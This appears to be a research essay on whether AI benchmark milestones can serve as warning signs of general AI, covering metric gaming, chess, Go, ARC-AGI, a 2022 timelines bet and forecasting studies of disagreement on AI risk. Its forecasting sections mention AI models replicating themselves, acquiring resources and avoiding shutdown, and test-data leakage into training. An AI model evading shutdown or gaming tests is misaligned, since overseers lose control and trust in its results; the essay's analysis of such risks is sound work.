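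Using several tests makes gaming harder. Thomas and Uminsky give the example of Clifford Chance, a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. Majka and El-Mhamdi also suggest combining measures, so that some of the errors average out. In the earlier example, systems that scored 80 on a single test had an average ability of 65. If nine tests have independent errors of the same size, systems that average 80 across them have an average ability of 77. But errors in AI tests are unlikely to be independent, because a developer that is careless about one leak is probably careless about others. If the correlation between the errors is 0.5, most of the benefit disappears and the average ability is only about 69.

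Thomas and Uminsky also advise against reducing a set of measures to a single score. A milestone needs some such reduction so that people can judge whether a system has reached it. A rule such as "pass seven of these ten tests" would provide one, but developers would then pursue the seven easiest. Newman illustrates the danger with a robot athlete that masters skiing, tennis, gymnastics and swimming. It seems close to completing the list of Olympic sports, but it has never played a team game. The group would do better to decide which abilities a system must have and require it to pass at least one test of each.

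Real-world outcomes are the hardest of these to fake. A customer who pays for a robot to do the laundry will notice if the clothes are still dirty. But such outcomes come only after someone has built, sold and installed the product, and by then much of the lead time that a warning is supposed to provide has passed.

People also game real outcomes when enough depends on them. Thomas and Uminsky describe how the US bank Wells Fargo took the number of products it sold each customer as a sign of a lasting relationship, and pushed its staff to raise that number. Staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. When the government in England set hospitals targets for waiting times in emergency departments, some hospitals made patients wait outside in queues of ambulances. Official figures showed that 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said that they had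 been.

The survey exposed the problem because hospitals weren't being judged on its results. A group that commits to an AI milestone could use a similar check. If the milestone is a public coding score, for example, the group could also ask a sample of programmers how much of the model's work they had to redo, and count the milestone as reached only if they were redoing less than before. The check would work best if the group didn't publish a ranking based on the programmers' answers, because a ranking would give developers a reason to aim at those answers as well.

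## What happened when earlier milestones were passed

Chess was a target for programmers long before there were AI benchmarks. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who worked on one of the first chess programs, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years, according to Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*. It took forty years. Time's *How Hard Is Chess* describes how outsiders tended to dismiss the whole field in the meantime.

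Simon got the date wrong. Other people made a different mistake. They said a milestone would require something close to general intelligence, and then a program reached it without any. Both mistakes are common in the older cases.

### Chess and Go

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter, who later criticised the Winograd test, predicted that no program built only for chess would ever beat everyone. He thought a program that could beat everyone would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and preferred to talk about poetry. He reasoned that real intelligence depends on the ability to step outside a system and see it as a whole. In effect, he gave a program almost no chance of becoming chess champion without general AI, which implies a very large likelihood ratio.

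IBM's Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov in February 1996, lost that match 4–2, and won the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. The program could only play chess. After the first match, Davis noted in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that it couldn't answer the question "What is checkmate?" He considered Hofstadter's prediction thoroughly disproved, but he also thought the match had proved Hofstadter right in a deeper sense, because Kasparov won by stepping outside the game to find out where the program was weak. Davis added that this point would stand even if a later program overcame that advantage, so he was counting Kasparov's win as support for a theory that a loss wouldn't have counted against.

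Kasparov's opinion of Deep Blue's intelligence fell as its results improved. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he described its pawn sacrifice in the first game of their 1996 match as his first glimpse of artificial intelligence. After losing the rematch, he wrote in The New York Review of Books' *The Chess Master and the Computer* that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

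Hofstadter told a reporter in February 1996 that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He then set the limit at music and literature, which he thought required a soul, but by 2023 he had given up that limit too. In an interview reproduced in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he listed the achievements that had together, rather than singly, overturned his beliefs: chess, Go, translation, answers to difficult questions, and even poetry. He had expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years, but now part of him thought five years, part thought twenty, and part had no idea.

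After 1997 many people looked to Go for a meaningful test, which has far too many possible positions for Deep Blue's kind of search. A New York Times writer claimed that year that beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing". The astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen Go player, told him it might take a hundred years or longer.

Some people who built game-playing programs made closer predictions of when a program would beat the best Go players. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, expected it to take about ten years. In 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, also said maybe ten years, though he disliked making predictions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Hsu was off by about a year, and Coulom, who had seven more years of progress to go on, was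 off by about eight.

In 2016, the Times writer spoke to Hut again and revisited his own claim, in an article that the Deccan Herald reprinted. Hut said he had been "way off". The writer no longer thought a Go victory was the sign he had said it would be. Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could recognise only patterns on Go boards, which it had learned from millions of examples, and couldn't have handled even a similar game with different rules.

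Before there was a strong Go program, people disagreed about what one would teach. David Fotland, who sold one of the few commercial Go programs, thought it would reveal more than chess had about making computers think like people. ChessBase's *Forget chess* predicted that number-crunching would win again. Fotland came closer. AlphaGo did search ahead, but it used learned networks to pick out the moves worth considering. In *AlphaGo* (January 2016), Silver and Hassabis defended games as a testing ground for flexible algorithms, and the record partly supports them. By the end of 2017 DeepMind had a single algorithm, AlphaZero, that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, although it had to train separately for each. Mitchell was right that the program was narrow, but the method was less so.

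### Winograd schemas and the Turing test

In 2012, the designers of the Winograd test claimed that anything that answered its questions correctly was very probably behaving in a way that people would call thinking. Two of them later concluded, with others, that the test had been inadequate.

Some of the best evidence for that verdict came from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019), by the team whose program reached 90.1% in November 2019. The team collected a much larger set of similar questions and filtered out those with word associations that hinted at the answer. The best programs scored at most 79.1% on this set, while people scored 94%. So passing on the 273 standard sentences didn't even guarantee passing on harder questions of the same kind.

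In 1950 Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner in his test would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled version of the test. Each participant chatted for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time and then had to pick the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt the character of a shy young person who knew internet slang, participants picked it as the human 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

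Turing set a low threshold, since a machine needs to fool the questioner only 30% of the time to pass. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that the researchers included for comparison, managed 23%. Without the character instructions, GPT-4.5 fooled participants about 36% of the time, which would have met Turing's threshold but is worse than chance. The instructions accounted for more than half of the final score, but they contained nothing about how to reason. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the test as a measure of how humanlike a machine seems, and only indirectly of its intelligence.

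Etzioni holds that a machine that truly passed the Turing test would already be at human level. Anyone who agrees can argue that five minutes with an ordinary member of the public isn't a true pass. A bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which runs until 2029, requires each judge to interview each candidate for two hours. A commitment to "the Turing test" that didn't specify the length of the conversation could therefore be met under one version of the test but not under another.

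### The bet of 2022

In April 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu, two researchers who forecast AI progress, published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They were responding to a forum post that gave more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years, and that urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to sound the alarm. They thought this was overstated and offered to bet up to $1,000 against it. They named seven milestones and predicted that AI would reach at most one of them by the deadline. Takers could choose even odds with a deadline of January 2026, or stake three times as much as Barnett and Besiroglu with a deadline of January 2030.

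The conditions were unusually detailed. For example, the robot had to have an error rate below 1%, and the bettors would settle any dispute by emailing the relevant paper's first author for a judgement. Results from cheating or from models trained on the test questions wouldn't count. Two people accepted. Tomás B. staked $500 against $500 on the earlier date, and Nathan Helm-Burger staked $1,500 against $500 on the later one.

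The odds were weaker evidence about general AI than they seemed. If each of the seven milestones independently had just a 23% chance of being reached by 2026, the chance of reaching at least two would be about 50%. The milestones weren't independent, since one strong model could reach several at once. The 2030 version of the bet was attractive only to someone who thought there was more than a 75% chance of reaching at least two, so critics complained that a person who believed the original 30% claim had no particular reason to accept. Barnett expected to lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

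The first surprise came within three months, when Google's Minerva scored over 50% on MATH, a set of competition problems for school students. The previous best, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, by then a small and old model. Barnett had known the problems mainly from examples that people had chosen to post. After Minerva's result he downloaded them and found that many needed only routine working. By March 2023 he had gone through the whole list of milestones and decided that nearly all of them were badly chosen.

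| Milestone | Barnett's later objection |
|---|---|
| Over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | Guessing already scores 25%, and the trend pointed to over 90% within a few years |
| A training run with 10³⁰ operations or $1 billion of cloud hardware | Computing power was doubling every six months, which was fast enough |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
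| Over 80% on the competition problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect code could pass the checks |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | The bettors may have relied on an exaggerated account of its difficulty |
| A robot that handles the dishes as fast as a person without breaking any | None: he still thought they were right |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles from Tesla's self-driving software | Self-driving was already quite good, and most people drive further than that in their lives |

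Barnett conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. Barnett didn't think he had technically lost yet. GPT-4 averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in each of 57 subjects, and he doubted GPT-4 had reached that. He paid because he expected to lose and thought winning on a technicality wouldn't be interesting. One of the winners accepted the money but reserved the right to return it if the world turned out unexpectedly well.

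The retrospective also needs some correction. About three years after the offer, a commenter observed that the benchmark and mathematics milestones had all been met, but the dishes and driving milestones had not, even though Barnett had dismissed the driving milestone as too easy. It's also unclear how a strict judge would have treated MATH, because researchers later found signs that its questions had leaked into training data. Nobody had to argue about this because the concessions came early.

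The milestones settled who paid whom in the bet, but no one had agreed what they would show about general AI. One commenter thought that Barnett, having lost a bet against dangerous AI within three to seven years, should now expect it in that time. Barnett disagreed. His median date for general AI had moved from about 2030 to 2025 if it meant high scores in college exams, and from about 2070 to 2047 if it meant radically transforming the human condition. The second change is still large, but Barnett's *Updating my AI timelines* (December 2022) gives mostly other reasons for it: his experience of using ChatGPT, a forecasting model he had built, the speed at which companies might increase their spending, and almost everyone else revising their dates.

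When someone suggested a second bet with a better list, he declined. He had concluded that making a good timelines bet is "really, really hard".

### The Olympiad and FrontierMath

The best advance commitment on record is for the Olympiad milestone. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave AI less than an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it more than 16%. Christiano also wrote that a gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That would double the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, which implies a likelihood ratio of 2. This is smaller than the invented researcher's ratio of 3 and far smaller than the ratio Hofstadter's theory implied for chess.

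OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The Olympiad's coordinators marked Google's answers, while OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its own. *LLM Gold on the IMO was predictable using METR HCAST extrapolation* notes that the cutoff for gold was 35 points out of 42. Each of the six problems is worth seven points, and the models solved five and failed the sixth, so they scored exactly 35. A year earlier, specialised DeepMind systems had scored 28, one point below that year's cutoff, although they had taken up to three days over some problems. A change of two points up or down could have moved the milestone by a year without any real difference in what AI could do.

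The same post argues that people could have foreseen the result from METR's time horizons. If a model could handle tasks that take a person 20 minutes, three doublings would bring it to 160 minutes, more than the average of 90 minutes that contestants have per problem. A commenter was suspicious of the phrase "was predictable" because it leaves room for adjusting the method after the fact. That seems fair. The calculation suggests that a forecaster with the right method could have done better than 8%, but Christiano's number is more useful evidence because he published it three years earlier.

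Some people demanded more of AI after models won gold medals, but that isn't necessarily moving the goalposts. *Hurtling through 2026*, for example, lists solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad as a low-end prediction for the year. Christiano had already treated the hardest problem as a separate milestone in 2022 and given it only a 4% chance, and the models failed to solve it in 2025.

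AI progressed even faster on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems from the research group Epoch AI. In 2024 the mathematician Terence Tao expected AI to need at least several years to solve the hardest problems he had seen from the first version. Epoch then added a harder tier, Tier 4, and the best score when it launched in July 2025 was about 5%. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

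The two scores aren't quite comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43, in an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The faulty answer key might have made a 90% milestone set in 2025 impossible to reach. But it can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 97.6%. Even if it had capped scores at 58%, AI scored only 5%, so it was still failing most of the sound problems.

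### ARC-AGI and its successors

The ARC-AGI tests come closest to testing for general AI, because François Chollet designed them to measure how well a system learns something new. The first version consists of puzzles with coloured grids in which a few examples show the rule. In 2019 he suggested that if a program could solve these as well as a person, it could also learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on them in December 2024, using a great deal of computing power. Chollet called it a breakthrough but denied that it was general AI, because it still failed some very easy tasks.

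During 2024 Chollet had repeatedly said that a pass wouldn't prove general AI, which counts against any charge that he moved the goalposts. He also said that general AI would have arrived when people could no longer think of tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. He predicted that o3 might score under 30% on a second version of the test that people would still find easy. When that version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, the best reasoning models scored in single figures. Less than a year later, Google reported a score of 84.6% for Gemini 3 Deep Think.

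The third version, from March 2026, puts systems into small interactive games without telling them the rules. People can solve all of the games. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the benchmark was released, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July. In September the foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each obtained with a different harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what it can remember. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's models, and 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

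OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models, and said it wasn't claiming that Astra was general AI. If someone had committed to changing her mind at 90% without specifying the harness, Astra would have both passed and failed. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, but the best available combination of model and software better shows what AI can do.

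By Chollet's criterion, how long each test stayed hard for AI matters more than any score. A system did well on the first test after about five years, on the second after about eleven months, and on the third after less than six months. Tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI seem to be getting harder to find, at least among tasks that fit on a screen.

### Etzioni's canaries in October 2026

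By any reasonable standard, AI has passed the milestone that Etzioni called a limited Turing test. Chatbots now routinely hold substantive conversations on rich topics. His own example, about Alexa and the Winograd schema, was already out of date when his article came out in February 2020. Three months earlier, a program from researchers at the institute he ran had reached 90.1% on Winograd schemas.

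People dispute whether the driving canary has been met. Kusano and colleagues (2025), at Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless taxis with human driving in the same cities, and found far fewer crashes that caused injuries. The taxis may well be safer than people on average, but they still don't meet Etzioni's description. He excluded limited self-driving cars and asked for one that handles odd situations as a person does. Waymo's cars work only in areas the company has chosen, and a number of them stopped in the road when a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights in December 2025.

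Etzioni's AI doctor milestone is further from being met, although machines can now do parts of the job. In *Towards Conversational Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*, Tu and colleagues (2025) had actors play patients in text conversations with a Google system and with family doctors. Specialists rated the system higher on most of their criteria, including diagnosis. The study tested the patient interview, which Etzioni thought image-reading programs were missing, but not physical examination, follow-up or responsibility for a real patient.

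The first canary, a program that formulates its own learning problems, is the hardest to judge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that completes well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled person a few days, but adds that "people still set our research priorities". In Etzioni's example, a teenager decides to learn to drive and then works on her weak parking. Current agents routinely do the second part, noticing when an attempt fails, working out why and trying something else. People still mostly choose the goal. It is difficult to tell from outside whether this is because models can't choose one or because companies don't want them to.

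One of Etzioni's four milestones has clearly been met, but his list includes no guidance on what to conclude from that. Under his plan, work on off-switches and red lines would have begun only in about 2023. If general AI arrived while self-driving cars still needed a map and a remote helper, the driving milestone would have failed as a warning sign. Some critics of the 2022 bet thought such a failure quite possible, because software that is extremely good at programming might become dangerous without ever learning to wash dishes.

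### Moved goalposts or easy tests

The oldest complaint about this record is that sceptics say a task needs intelligence until a machine does it. Hofstadter on chess and the New York Times writer on Go are the clearest examples, because both published what the milestone would mean and withdrew it afterwards. The Winograd designers did something similar, though their original claim was more cautious. Chollet doesn't belong on this list, and neither does Christiano, who gave a modest probability of an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before any had done so.

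The other reading is that the tests were easier than people believed. Chess and the Winograd schemas support it best, because the programs that succeeded at them could do very little else. It also fits five of the milestones in the 2022 bet, if Barnett judged them correctly. On this reading, Hofstadter and the Times writer were right to take back what they had said, because Deep Blue obviously wasn't a general intelligence.

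Both readings can be true of the same person. A sceptic who says that Go needed less intelligence than he thought has explained why the victory isn't evidence of general AI, but not why he expected it to take a hundred years when it took nineteen. He badly misjudged what would be difficult for machines, which should make him less confident in his later forecasts, including any about general AI. People who explain a milestone away usually don't acknowledge such errors, but Hut frankly admitted he was wrong about the date, and Barnett said he was shocked at how poorly he had reasoned.

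The table separates the timing of each milestone from what its winner could do outside the test.

| Milestone | Forecast | Passed | What else the system could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chess champion | Simon, 1957: within ten years | 1997, thirty years late | Nothing |
| Top Go player | Hut, 1997: perhaps a hundred years | 2016, about eighty years early | Nothing, though the method worked for other games |
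| 90% on Winograd schemas | The 2017 panellist: not within two years | November 2019, so he was probably right | A few language tasks |
| Five-minute Turing test | Turing, 1950: about fifty years | 2025, about 25 years late | A great deal |
| Olympiad gold | Christiano, 2022: under 8% by 2025 | July 2025 | A great deal |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Tao, 2024, on an easier set: several years at least | September 2026, after about two years | A great deal |

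An early pass doesn't by itself indicate wide ability. A narrow system won at Go very early, while a broadly capable model passed the Turing test late. Teams built Deep Blue and AlphaGo, in the upper half of the table, for one game each, but general-purpose language models passed the later tests in the lower half. Anyone could have seen those models' wider abilities without waiting for an Olympiad result, so the newer milestones deserve only limited credit as predictors, even though they look better than chess.

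Cotra noted in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that AI agents were beating human experts at tasks done in one go but succeeding less often on long, open-ended projects. Nearly every milestone in the table is a task done in one go. The two exceptions in the 2022 bet, the dishes and the driving, are the ones still unmet. Yudkowsky's argument about selection predicts some of this, since a list like Barnett's will contain several feats whose difficulty people had overestimated. It doesn't predict that both unmet milestones would involve moving objects about in the world, which suggests that most of these tests don't adequately cover physical tasks.

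The number of surprises also matters. One early pass is easy to attribute to a misjudged test. Suppose a surprise has a 30% chance of happening if AI is progressing as fast as a sceptic thinks, and a 60% chance if it is progressing faster. One surprise then doubles the odds that progress is faster, and five independent ones would multiply them by 32. MATH, MMLU, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI aren't independent, because related models passed them all, so the true figure is much lower than 32. But a sceptic who explains each surprise separately as an easy test ignores the evidence from the earlier ones. Hofstadter explained chess that way, but by 2023 he no longer dismissed new surprises like this.

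Some people draw a conclusion from the argument itself. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* compares general AI to a holiday in New York: everyone agrees on the destination until they arrive and start arguing about which theatre. Its author puts this into a formula. Let V be the chance of a widespread dispute if general AI hasn't arrived, divided by the chance of one if it has, and let p be the prior probability that it has arrived. Then:

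probability after a dispute = 1 / (1 + V × (1 − p) / p)

If p is 20% and disputes are ten times as likely after general AI arrives (V = 0.1), the result is 71%. If V is 0.8, the result is only 24%. A V of 0.8 seems more realistic, because people have other reasons to argue about whether general AI has arrived. Companies gain from announcing it, and definitions differ even among people who agree about what current models can do. One reply pointed out that people also disagree heavily about what the Second Coming will look like, and that this doesn't mean it is any closer. Another commenter, who defined general AI by whether AIs can build structures that enclose a star, didn't think other people's disagreement over the term was a reason to expect such structures sooner.

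None of this shows how long before general AI any milestone came. If general AI hasn't arrived, we know only the minimum lead times, which grow every year: 29 years from the chess championship, ten from Go, nearly seven from the Winograd schemas and just over one from Olympiad gold. Olympiad gold would have given about five years' warning if general AI came in 2030, and about 25 if it came in 2050. If Dean Ball is right that Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically general AI, it gave four months.

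## Whether agreed milestones would narrow disagreement

Barnett and the people who took his bet agreed in advance on seven milestones, but after he lost, he and a critic still disagreed about what the loss meant for general AI. Supporters of agreed warning signs usually assume that better milestones would prevent such disagreement, and that opponents' views would move closer together once AI reached one. A group that studies forecasting has tested a version of that assumption.

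In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) to estimate threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. After months of discussion, neither group had persuaded the other much.

### Eight weeks of argument

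*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, which the institute ran in April and May 2023. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Everyone estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a near-total collapse lasting at least a million years.

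The participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for "cruxes", events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. They and the organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions that participants answered in about ten minutes each, and four that they spent about an hour on. The median sceptic spent 80 hours in total, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

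The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe went from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, and the median concerned participant's went from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said this was because of new political and public attention to AI risk, not because of anything a sceptic had said. Misunderstanding probably wasn't the main obstacle to agreement, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

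The best crux was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, 49 had this as their most useful question. Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the pairs by how much the question would narrow their disagreement, and the pair in the middle looked like this:

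| | Sceptic | Concerned participant | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't by the end of 2030 | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic gave the finding a 15% chance and the concerned participant gave it 31.5%. Using a combined figure of about 22%, Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that resolving the question should close 5.35% of the gap, or 1.2 points. They measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale. Weighting the gaps in the table directly gives about one point, so roughly 95% of the disagreement would remain on either measure.

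This pair's disagreement narrows only if testers find nothing. If AI reaches the milestone, the two will be almost eight points further apart than before, which is a problem for anyone who wants a warning sign to unite people when it appears.

The study was small, and the organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so people with more moderate views might converge more. It also asked about catastrophe rather than general AI. Both groups already expected something close to general AI by 2100. Asked how likely AI was to exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by then, the median sceptic said 90% and the median concerned participant said 88%. They differed much more over what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.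 A milestone might do more to narrow disagreement about when general AI will arrive, but this study didn't test that.

### Why the gap can widen

Reaching a milestone can widen the disagreement between two reasonable people, as an invented example shows. A worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. He thinks AI has a 30% chance of reaching a certain milestone, and would raise his estimate of catastrophe to 34% if it did and lower it to 14% if it didn't. A sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. She gives AI a 10% chance of reaching the milestone, and would move to 2.8% if it did and 0.8% if it didn't. The gap between their estimates of catastrophe starts at 19 percentage points, and would grow to about 31 if AI reached the milestone or shrink to about 13 if it didn't.

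The sceptic's estimate stays low because it started very low, not because she is stubborn. Bayes' rule multiplies odds, and the milestone nearly triples hers but only about doubles his. Even if they both accepted a likelihood ratio of 3, he would go from 20% to 43% and she would go from 1% to 3%, so the gap between them would roughly double.

If he moves to 34%, she would have to move to 15% to keep the gap from growing, which requires a likelihood ratio of about 17. She would have to reach 34% to close the gap, which requires a ratio of about 51. His move requires a ratio of 2. A milestone that raises both estimates can therefore close the gap only if it is far stronger evidence for her than for him.

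She also can't consistently promise to change her estimate that much in response to an event she considers likely. Her current estimate has to equal the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by how probable each outcome is. If a milestone would take her from 1% to 34%, she can give it at most a 1 in 34 chance, or about 3%. One sceptic in the study guessed that there was a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. The sceptic realised this meant the current forecast was too low, and raised it tenfold.

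The ideal crux is an event that two people would interpret in the same way but strongly disagree about how likely it is. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary people who put the chance of extinction at 1% and 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because one gives that growth a 1% chance and the other 44%, so their estimates will converge either way. The real participants found nothing like this, and disagreed about what the events would mean as well as whether they would happen.

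Several milestones together might do what a single one can't. Suppose AI reaches six, one after another, and both invented forecasters give each a likelihood ratio of 3 and treat them as independent:

| Milestones reached | Worried forecaster | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| 1 | 43% | 3% | 40 points |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 66 points |
| 5 | 98% | 71% | 27 points |
| 6 | 99% | 88% | 11 points |

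After the third milestone, an observer would probably conclude that the evidence was increasing the disagreement between the two, although they agree about every piece of it. Real milestones are rarely independent, so it would take more than six. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would respond to several events at once, so a long list of milestones might close more of the gap than their 5% figure suggests.

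### Scoring a question

The institute scores how useful a question is to one person by its value of information, or VOI. Let U be the outcome people ultimately care about, here a catastrophe, and C the milestone. Then:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

P(U | C) is the person's estimate of U if AI reaches the milestone. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability q is from an old one p:

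D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

D is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows the more the estimate changes. The VOI is therefore the change the person expects, averaged over both outcomes. With logarithms to base 10, the invented worried forecaster's VOI is 0.3 × 0.0232 + 0.7 × 0.0053, or about 0.011. The sceptic's is about 0.0006.

These scores are hard to compare, because someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn. The institute therefore divides each score by the highest one possible for that person, which is the score for learning with certainty whether the catastrophe would happen. For the invented milestone, the worried forecaster's score is 4.9% of that maximum and the sceptic's is 2.3%. Both would be high by the standards of the 2023 study, yet the milestone would widen the gap between the two if AI reached it. Because a question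 can be informative to both sides without bringing them together, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the expected change in disagreement separately.

VOI weights each change by its probability, so shocking events that a person considers almost impossible score low. The median sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second deadlier or costlier than the first. But the sceptics gave that only about a 0.2% chance, so the question scored poorly. Such a pair of disasters may still be a good warning sign for a government that cares more about being ready for the worst case than about what it expects to learn.

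In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used the same score to find questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, though the interviewee could first assume that an earlier event had happened. The resulting tree runs from nearer events to later ones, with probabilities on its branches. Unlike Cremer and Whittlestone's maps of which capabilities enable others, these trees show what a person would conclude from each event.

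The team turned the interview answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their minds. They also rated ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is a fairly weak test, because the sites' users don't choose questions for what they indicate about extinction. The second-best popular question, the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor on the Turing test, scored 0.27% of the maximum.

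The highest-scoring question from the interviews, at 6.34%, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and people failing to respond effectively. The next, at 3.55%, was about AI systems depriving many people of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing their assets for over a year. The superforecasters were relatively sceptical, and if other sceptics resemble them, the signs most likely to change their minds may come too late to be of much use as warnings, because both questions describe harms rather than achievements.

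### Whose evidence counts

In the 2023 study, the most informative question for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster would come to put the risk at 5% or more. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, who work on making AI pursue the goals people intend, would halve their estimates.

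The median sceptic would have learned nothing from the question about alignment researchers, which Rosenberg and colleagues expected to widen the gap between the middle pair from 30 points to about 33. They think participants saw a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that good evidence had appeared, but didn't trust people on the other side in the same way. If so, even a milestone endorsed by 70% of AI researchers may do little to sway the people who most need persuading.

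Some familiar milestones were of little or no use as cruxes. The median person on either side wouldn't have changed their view if US economic growth averaged 4% a year until 2030, or if AI wrote review articles for respectable journals and several of the most popular phone apps. Even an AI solution to one of several famous open problems in mathematics had little value as a crux for either group. The sceptics gave it a 20% chance and the concerned gave it 10%, but the sceptics didn't think it had much to do with catastrophe.

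Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Ten of the 22 said a year of more than 15% global economic growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Even the best crux had this problem, because a few concerned participants would have been reassured that testers had caught the abilities in time.

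People disagree partly because they imagine different events when they read the same words. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying governments, while a sceptic may picture a technicality. A commenter on a Forecasting Research Institute forum post asked whether avoiding shutdown meant keeping spare copies running or breaking into secured private computing clusters, which the commenter considered much harder. Tighter wording would help with this, but not with the disagreement over economic growth, which participants could already measure.

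People's predictions of how they would change their minds were also unstable. After ten minutes' thought, concerned participants gave a median estimate that the two escalating disasters would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, below where they had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. Concerned participants also tended to say that particular policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet three of them lowered their estimates during the study because of the political response to AI. A commitment someone writes down in ten minutes may therefore be a poor guide to what they will believe later.

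*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests using an opponent's chain of questions and assigning one's own probabilities to them. This would show two people whether they disagree about an event's likelihood or its meaning, though it wouldn't necessarily bring them to agree. The arrival of the deadline will, on its own, settle only disagreement about whether the event would happen.

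### What has happened since

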